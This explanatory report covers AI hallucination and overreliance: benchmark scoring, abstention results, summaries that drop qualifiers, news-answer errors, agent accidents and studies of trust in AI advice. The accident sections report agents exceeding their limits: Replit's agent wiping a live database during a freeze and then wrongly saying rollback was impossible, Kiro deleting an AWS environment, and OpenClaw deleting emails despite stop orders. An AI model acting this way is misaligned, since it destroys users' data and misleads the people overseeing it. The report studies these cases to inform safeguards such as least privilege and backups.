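Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks don't reward abstaining either.

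This proves that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* identifies the most direct way a benchmark can change a model, which is that developers also train on its questions, and the model then gets no reward for any response without the right number in it. Otherwise, the benchmark's influence depends on developers choosing the versions that score best. Developers can reward abstention in their own training whatever the public benchmarks do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, which makes these choices for its own models.

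They propose changing how the established benchmarks are marked and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does in real life, but they concede that this harm varies too much between uses for one benchmark to capture. An arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is told what it is, just as students can decide sensibly when to leave a question blank if they know the penalty.

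### Training on what people prefer

Another cause is training on human preferences, which also encourages sycophancy. If people prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, the model learns to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that using a second LLM to grade the answers, as developers often do to save money, makes the problem worse.

OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, give some evidence of the effect. On multiple-choice questions, the model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards the model for preferred answers, and less well afterwards. The charts cover one model from 2023 and don't measure its tone. However, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) cites other studies in which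 preference training made models more helpful but also unduly confident, or less able to hedge.

Preference training has also reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to Kalai and colleagues. A user may therefore see fewer errors after such training but get less warning of those that remain.

### What the newest models do when they don't know

Some benchmarks do penalise wrong answers, including AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, describes the benchmark as a test of whether models can recall facts and abstain when they can't. The original version had 6,000 questions, written by an LLM from authoritative sources, on business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. Models must answer from memory. One question, reproduced in *Beyond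 Confidence* (2026), is when the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero on a 6,000-question benchmark released in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13. A model that gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would also score zero, which would match or beat 36 of the 40 models.

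The best scores have since risen a great deal. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so a model with a rate of 50% may be wrong on far fewer than half of the questions.

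Artificial Analysis lists only the top three models on each measure in its headline results, but we can work out or put limits on most of the missing figures from the definitions. Figures marked ≈, "at most" or "at least" were calculated this way and rounded.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 54 | 11% |
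| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | 48 | at most ≈53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | 46 | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most ≈48% | ≈2–4% | at least ≈50% | at most 46 | 4% |

Cohere's Command A+ had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 14%. No OpenAI model was in the top three on any of the measures.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Argon usually avoided giving a wrong answer in that situation, and it didn't fully answer at least half of the questions. This caution is fairly new. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, and the highest accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5. Accuracy has risen since then even though version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become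 too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *k* points, Fable scores about 68 − 22*k* and Carbon about 59 − 5*k*, so Fable is better only if *k* is below roughly one half. Fable might therefore suit someone looking for ideas who will check them all anyway. For a question about a drug dose, *k* is much higher and Carbon is clearly better. Argon makes even fewer errors, but it would overtake Carbon only if *k* were at least four, and possibly much higher, because Argon's accuracy may be well below 48%.

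The hallucination rate doesn't penalize excessive caution, since a model could reduce its rate to zero by never answering. *KARL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to abstain, uses a score designed to prevent this. If a model answers most questions, its score depends mainly on avoiding wrong answers, but if it mostly abstains, its score depends on how many questions it gets right.

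Hedging every answer is no better. If a model is right 70% of the time and describes every answer as "70% likely", its calibration error is zero, but users still can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Hedges are only useful if they fall mainly on the wrong answers. A company also needs the model's confidence to be lower on wrong answers if it wants to use that confidence to decide which cases a person should see.

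AA-Omniscience is good evidence that developers can build models that abstain, and that leading models still differ enormously in how often they do. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot is wrong, because its questions are deliberately obscure and most chatbots can look things up.

### How a summary loses its qualifiers

A model summarising a document can overstate the facts, even though they are in the text it was given, by leaving out details that limit a claim. A study of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this finding by writing that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the condition. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, changed "was" to "is", and added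 "safe" although the original conclusion was about blood sugar.

Peters and Chin-Yee, who report this example, looked for three kinds of change. A finding about a particular group can become a claim about a whole category, without a qualifier such as "many" or "75%". The past tense, which ties a result to one sample, can become the present. A description can also become a recommendation, as when evidence that patients benefited from a therapy becomes advice to prescribe it. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it had any of these features.

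They tested ten LLMs on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and on 100 full medical articles, and collected 4,900 summaries in all. Overall, the summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a generalized conclusion that the abstracts themselves had. The figures for the newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025 on the 100 medical abstracts, varied widely:

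| Share with a generalized conclusion | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models worse, and DeepSeek much worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, but they didn't test that explanation. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. However, most people use chatbots through a website that doesn't offer this setting.

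Human writers exaggerate too, so LLM summaries need to be compared with theirs. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the LLM summaries with ones that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The LLM summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the gap would probably have been smaller if the human summaries had come from a university press office rather than from experts writing for other experts.

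The study's measure is strict. It counts "is associated with a lower incidence" as broader than "was associated with a lower incidence", a difference many readers would not notice. It also does not assess whether the broader claim is true. If later trials have confirmed a result, the present tense may be justified, and a summary that kept every dose, date and subgroup would be nearly as long as the abstract. The dulaglutide case is more worrying than a change of tense, but the measure counts them equally. The percentages are therefore best read as how often models broaden claims, not how often they mislead readers.

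Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weak support, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced generalized conclusions in 40% of cases, against 20% for the abstracts. With only 100 abstracts, a lack of statistical significance doesn't mean the two generalized equally often. All the models they tested are also now out of date. Newer models in the study mostly did worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away, but this doesn't show how current models perform.

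### News answers

Leaving out the date of a news report can turn a true statement into a false one. When a BBC journalist asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it used a BBC article from 2006 to answer that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford".

This example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's own news where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

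They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The 45% includes answers whose only significant problems were with something other than accuracy. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for example because the cited page didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The figure for the other three assistants together was about 34%. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of its answers.

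The raters may have marked harshly, since they worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, often without permission, and which were campaigning for tighter regulation of AI companies. But some of the errors are hard to attribute to harsh marking. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. When a Portuguese broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

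Across 3,113 questions, including some added by individual broadcasters, the assistants refused to answer only 17 (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Most of that change may be due to one product, since Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the earlier study. But the EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard attributed this to chatbots gaining web search, which meant they always had something to base an answer on. One BBC journalist complained that when Gemini was asked about something nobody yet knew, it offered an explanation instead of saying that the answer was unknown.

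Answers to the BBC's own questions improved overall even as refusals became less common. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in six months, and inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The two rounds used somewhat different questions and product versions, so only the general direction is reliable. A guide for developers that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists both an over-confident tone and the refusal of legitimate news questions as faults.

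According to Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, a Polish replication in January 2026 by the readership research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa produced results close to the international ones. The EBU (2025) says it is looking for ways to repeat its own study regularly. A new round could show whether models that decline to answer obscure questions from memory also admit they don't know when a web search returns plenty of material but no answer.

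## How do AI agents do damage by taking shortcuts?

An agent can act on a wrong conclusion before anyone has read it. The damage often comes from an operational shortcut, a step that completes the assigned task but breaks something the instructions didn't mention, using permissions that someone gave the agent. Suppose a manager asks an agent to free up space on a server, and it does so by deleting five years of invoices. The manager never said to keep the invoices because a human colleague would have known to.

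Real accidents fit this definition loosely. In some, the user had stated the rule that the agent broke. In one that the press attributed to AI, a person took the damaging step.

### Replit and the live database

Replit runs a "vibe coding" service, where users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. He had ordered a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. According to his account on SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capitals.

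The agent nevertheless had direct access to the live database. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production (the version real users depend on), as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Lemkin hadn't realised the agent had this access, because he assumed the version he was experimenting with had its own database. When some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. They wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

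The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back, though heise online puts the lost working time at around 100 hours. The wrong advice could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which press reports quoted, is poor evidence of the cause. An LLM asked to explain its own behaviour produces a plausible explanation that may not match what happened, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

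Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, and the published app uses a different one. This separation would protect the live data even if the agent ignored warnings again.

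### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down in mainland China. Four people told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

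Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud spending, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to the AWS statement that The Decoder published.

These accounts are compatible. Someone gave the agent too much power, and the agent used it badly. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate to fix a fault by taking down a working service. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, is sensible on either account. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for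 Kiro. That goal gave staff a reason to hand work to the agent.

Amazon's shopping site had a separate run of failures in March 2026, with four severe incidents in one week, including an outage of about six hours on 5 March (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). Shoppers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and the later one no longer mentioned AI.

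Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement, since the bad advice and the poor containment both contributed.

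The engineer's error closely resembles the Meta forum incident and was not an agent's shortcut. It also seems to have caused only a small part of the damage. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and relayed by NDTV, Amazon lost 120,000 orders on 2 March in a disruption partly triggered by its AI assistant Q. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million after someone deployed a change to live systems without the formal documentation and approval process. About 98% of the orders lost in these two incidents came from the second, which NDTV's report doesn't link to AI.

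Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to its most important parts. NDTV reported that for 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers, more documentation and automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports a different requirement, that junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

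Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. This contradicts The Decoder's report but may be compatible with NDTV's, since a rule covering every change to a critical system doesn't single out changes made with AI.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to look through an email inbox. It was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

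The agent started deleting messages. Willison describes screenshots in which Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. One command was meant to trash every message older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably recover most of them.

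Her explanation is that the instruction, which was her only protection, disappeared. An LLM can only work with a limited amount of text at once. When a long session exceeds that limit, the software "compacts" it by replacing earlier text with a shorter summary. This summary can lose qualifiers, much as research summaries lose doses and dates. If it leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model continues the job without that condition.

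This also explains why weeks of success on a small test inbox had misled her. Suppose an agent can hold 150,000 words, and each email takes up 300. A test inbox of 50 emails uses a tenth of the space, so compaction never happens. A real inbox fills the space after 500 emails. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

Afterwards the agent saved a rule in its long-term memory that it should ask first. This helps if the software reloads the memory after each compaction, but the rule is only a written instruction, which the model might not follow.

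### Why agents take shortcuts

One cause of shortcuts is that developers judge an agent by whether it completes its task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) notes that optimising an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

Suppose an agent can repair a service by patching it, which works 80% of the time and harms nothing, or by deleting and rebuilding it, which works 95% of the time but causes an outage. If a completed repair earns one point and an outage costs *c* points, deletion has the higher expected score when

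0.95 − *c* > 0.80, or *c* < 0.15

If the scoring ignores outages, *c* is zero and deletion scores highest. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues call such damage a negative side effect. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in the way of the box it is moving.

Adding a penalty for outages would fix this example, but a developer can't list everything an agent might break. Much of what matters is local knowledge that nobody has put in the prompt. An engineer writing for freeCodeCamp describes a company that had spent three months moving to a new version of the code that checks users' logins. An agent used the old version for three new features, and the tests passed because user records still existed in both databases. The schedule for the move was in a six-month-old chat thread, and only the reviewer knew the rule that new features should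 use the new version. In a related problem, the AI tool at Amazon did find local knowledge in the company's wiki, but it was out of date.

Long sessions can cause the compaction problem that Yue had, but an agent may also ignore an instruction for other reasons. Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's even though he had repeated it many times. A rule in a chat is text that influences the model's next step, and it can't block an action. In ordinary software, a freeze can be a lock that rejects changes, but Replit was still developing a mode that would enforce a freeze.

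Some actions also can't be undone, so a brief error can cause a lasting loss. Lee Boonstra, a software engineer at Google, gives an example in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026). She asked an agent to create a button and left it in a mode that approved its actions automatically. The agent clicked the new button, which was meant for a different agent that sent email. Because nobody had specified an address for the email agent, the first agent connected to an old version of it that had no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false emails. Boonstra could delete the button, but her colleagues had already read the messages.

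### How often does this happen?

Public data on these accidents are scarce. Lemkin and Yue described theirs on social media, and the Amazon cases emerged through leaks. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. The closest available figure to an accident rate comes from an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which an automatic reviewer refused seven of 10,000 agent actions. The figure doesn't measure accidents, because the reviewer stopped those actions. The reviewer may also have refused some harmless actions and approved some harmful ones.

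A user's own experience is less reassuring than it seems. If an agent has completed *n* similar tasks without an accident, the highest accident rate *q* that remains reasonably plausible is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 tasks without an accident, the accident rate could still be about 3%. An agent that causes an accident in one task in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 without one. At 20 tasks a day, it would cause about seven accidents a year. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but Yue's real inbox differed from what the agent had handled before.

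### Permissions, backups and staged changes

Access control checks which person or program is making a request and whether they are allowed to do what they ask. It stops an intruder who has no permission to delete a database. Replit's agent had permission, so its commands would have passed the same check as a sensible deletion, and better passwords or encryption would not have stopped them.

Narrower permissions do help, because they limit what a legitimate user can break. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In all of these accidents, the agent had more access than its task required.

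| Accident | What the task called for | What the agent could do | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Work on a test copy, with no changes during the freeze | Change the live database | Yes, with a rollback |
| AWS | Resolve a problem with one service | Delete the environment the service ran in | Yes, but the outage reportedly lasted 13 hours |
| Yue's inbox | Read emails and make suggestions | Trash and archive emails | Probably, for most emails |
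| Google emails | Create a button | Trigger a working email system | No |

Yue's case has the simplest solution. She wanted suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough, and losing the instruction would then have been harmless. But she would have had to delete the emails herself or grant more access later. People find such limits annoying and loosen them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which allows an agent to run almost any program written in that language.

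Boonstra's team now checks permissions before an agent uses any tool. It also removed the old email agents and replaced the names and email addresses in its templates with placeholders, so that an agent has no real address to send to.

Backups limit the loss when an agent does something destructive within its permissions. They need to be stored where the agent can't delete them, or it could destroy both the database and its backup. They also need to be recent. A company that makes one copy each night can lose almost a full day's data if an accident happens late in the evening. Staff should also practise restoring the copies, so that they don't have to ask the agent that caused the accident whether a rollback is possible. But backups can't recall an email or bring back an order that a customer has since placed elsewhere.

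Staged changes limit how many people an error reaches. Engineers try a change on a test copy, then on a small share of live traffic, and extend it to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose Amazon had first applied the change of 5 March to 1% of shoppers, and had noticed the fault and reversed it after half an hour instead of six hours. If orders were spread evenly over that time, the loss would have been

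6,300,000 × 0.01 × (0.5 ÷ 6) = 5,250 orders

Releasing a change in stages only works if the fault shows up quickly and the change can be limited to a few shoppers. A mistake in a database that every shopper uses would affect all of them. The old login code at freeCodeCamp's example company would have passed every stage because it worked. Only someone who knew about the move to the new version could have seen the problem.

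### When an AI has already approved the change

People take shortcuts too, such as skipping their own check because an AI has already done one. In *Our AI Code Review Workflow, 7 Months Later*, a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object describes now telling an agent what the code should do, having it write the code, and reading the result. Because the developer works less directly with the code, they find it harder to absorb how everything fits together and rely "pretty heavily" on an AI review to find problems.

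Boonstra describes a more complete loss of attention at Google. Faced with a constant stream of small requests from agents, developers on her team began to click "Approve" reflexively, without checking the work.

Accounts like these are weak evidence. Each comes from one person at one company, and people who write about how they work on a company blog aren't a random sample. Google also sells AI tools, but that gives Boonstra little reason to invent a problem with them. The accounts show that the habit exists and how it can develop, but not how common it is or how many extra faults get through.

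An AI reviewer also adds less protection if it shares the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the code. The Rust Project, which maintains the Rust programming language, warns contributors that LLMs sometimes prefer text written by LLMs, particularly text from the same model. It tells them to treat an AI review as advice and never to rely on the model that wrote a change as the only reviewer of that change. Even a different model might have missed the old login code if nobody had told it about the new version.

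Some companies have openly removed the human reviewer for some code changes. Vercel, which hosts websites, says that an agent reviews and merges 58% of the changes to one of its largest codebases, and that the average time to merge a change has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. The customer-service software company Intercom puts its figure at 19.2% in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its agent won't approve large changes, and the engineer responsible must watch each release and be ready to reverse it. These are the companies' own accounts of systems they are proud of. But a company that removes a reviewer on purpose knows that no person has checked the change and can prepare for errors after release, whereas a reviewer who clicks "Approve" without reading leaves a record of a check that never happened.

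## Why do people act on weak AI outputs without checking them?

Skipping a check is often sensible. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check that would catch the error costs *c*. The check is worth making only if

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a check takes £5 of staff time and a wrong answer would cost £100, it pays to check when the AI system is wrong more than 5% of the time. The developers at Google who approved agents' requests by reflex may have been roughly making this calculation. But few users know how often the system is wrong. They have to guess from how an answer reads and whether earlier answers turned out to be right, which they often never learn.

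### Film trivia with a bad adviser

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured what people do when a wrong answer is always available. In five online experiments, 3,132 people tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write "I don't know", and some could also get advice from an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash.

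The researchers picked these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

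People with AI gave more answers than those without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have dropped a correct answer, or one they would have reached alone, in favour of the model's. The size of the drop in accuracy is less revealing because the model was nearly always wrong, and it does not estimate how often AI misleads people in everyday life. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered five of the six questions correctly, though they failed on the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

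Capraro told IBM Think that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". People who get advice from another person typically move only about a third of the way towards it. The participants may still have been delegating sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was bad, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually found chatbots right has some reason to answer a question they would otherwise leave blank, and to feel surer of the answer. The experiments can't distinguish this kind of trust from a general loss of the habit of doubting, and nobody has yet repeated them with an AI that is usually right.

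Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones with money helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the version that reminded them of this at every question, people with the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%.

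That still left 76% wrong. Over six questions, the payment rule would have cost them an average of

6 × 10 cents × (0.76 − 0.16) = 36 cents

People without the AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right and 32% wrong, which would have cost them 3 cents.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't see it.

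### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant after a run of bad advice. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those again. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

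In the first three experiments, the adviser was an LLM that could have answered the questions correctly on its own, but the researchers told it which answer to argue for. This let them control whether it was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. They also had it agree with each participant on two of the four, so that agreement alone gave no clue to its quality. The drawback is that the researchers told the LLM to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually unintended.

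On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. Jones and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they switched to the assistant's answer. Some people would have switched anyway, so the researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a 40% chance for someone with a confidence of 0.2 and a 2.5% chance for someone with a confidence of 0.95.

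The table shows the share of participants whom the assistant persuaded in conversation.

| Fifth question | Did participants learn the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant right on the first four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
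| One they were confidently right about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One they were confidently right about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When participants learned the right answers, they followed the assistant with the good record much more often than the one with the bad record. The assistant's record made no detectable difference when participants didn't learn the answers. The gap between 48% and 38% could be chance, since each figure is based on about 50 people, so it isn't enough to conclude that people prefer a bad assistant.

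In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question regardless of how it had done on the first four. Among people who had seen it get all four right, 67% switched from a correct answer to its wrong one, even though their average confidence in the correct answer had been about 95%. Feedback on the earlier questions had taught them to trust the assistant, so they followed it on a question they could have answered correctly without it.

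Participants who got no feedback did notice some errors. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting several false claims didn't make them more suspicious of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

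Even people who reached that conclusion didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, participants who had learned that the assistant got the first four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its answer to the fifth. About 40% would have switched by chance because they were unsure of their own answer, so the assistant's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests. Still, with only two options, its record was a reason to choose the answer it didn't give.

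The third experiment tested whether these results depend on the assistant's skill in argument. About half of the participants received a one-line hint that named an answer but gave no reasons. Hints persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, the hints persuaded 25% of people if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Feedback therefore seems to matter even when a system only states its answer.

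The participants in these three experiments were psychology students at one American university, aged about 21 on average. They earned nothing extra for being right, and each had only five short conversations. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than the others, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

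### Length, polish, warmth and a good record

People who can't see outcomes have to judge an answer by its appearance, and length is one misleading cue. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. According to Koch's summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

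Steyvers and colleagues also used the expected calibration error to compare people's confidence in the answers with the models' internal confidence. The models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than participants' confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions participants mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, but the standard explanations didn't convey it.

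Polished writing can also hide an omission. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. They could use a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed one key step. Those who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step. In a second experiment, participants randomly assigned to receive the AI's plan became more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

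People can become overconfident even when the AI has helped them. Koch describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved problems like those on the American law school admission test. Those with an LLM scored about three points higher than the comparison figure for people without one, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

The evidence about warmth is weaker. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, while others saw one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers significantly more often. However, the increase was almost as large for right answers, and the effect was not statistically significant when all answers were combined.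 Warmth may make people more agreeable in general, or the result may be due to chance. Jones and colleagues found that people more often gave in to an assistant that flattered them, but the study didn't assign flattery at random, so this could have other causes.

A good record is a better cue than length or emojis because it is evidence of accuracy, but only on similar tasks, as Summer Yue found when she moved OpenClaw to her real inbox. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, gave them feedback, and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before and 55% if it had been right half the time, while the figures for human advisers were only slightly different, at 51% and 45%. But even on the first question, before it had a record, GPT-5 persuaded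 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Trust in the AI started high, and the main effect of feedback was to lower it when the AI did badly.

### Who checks

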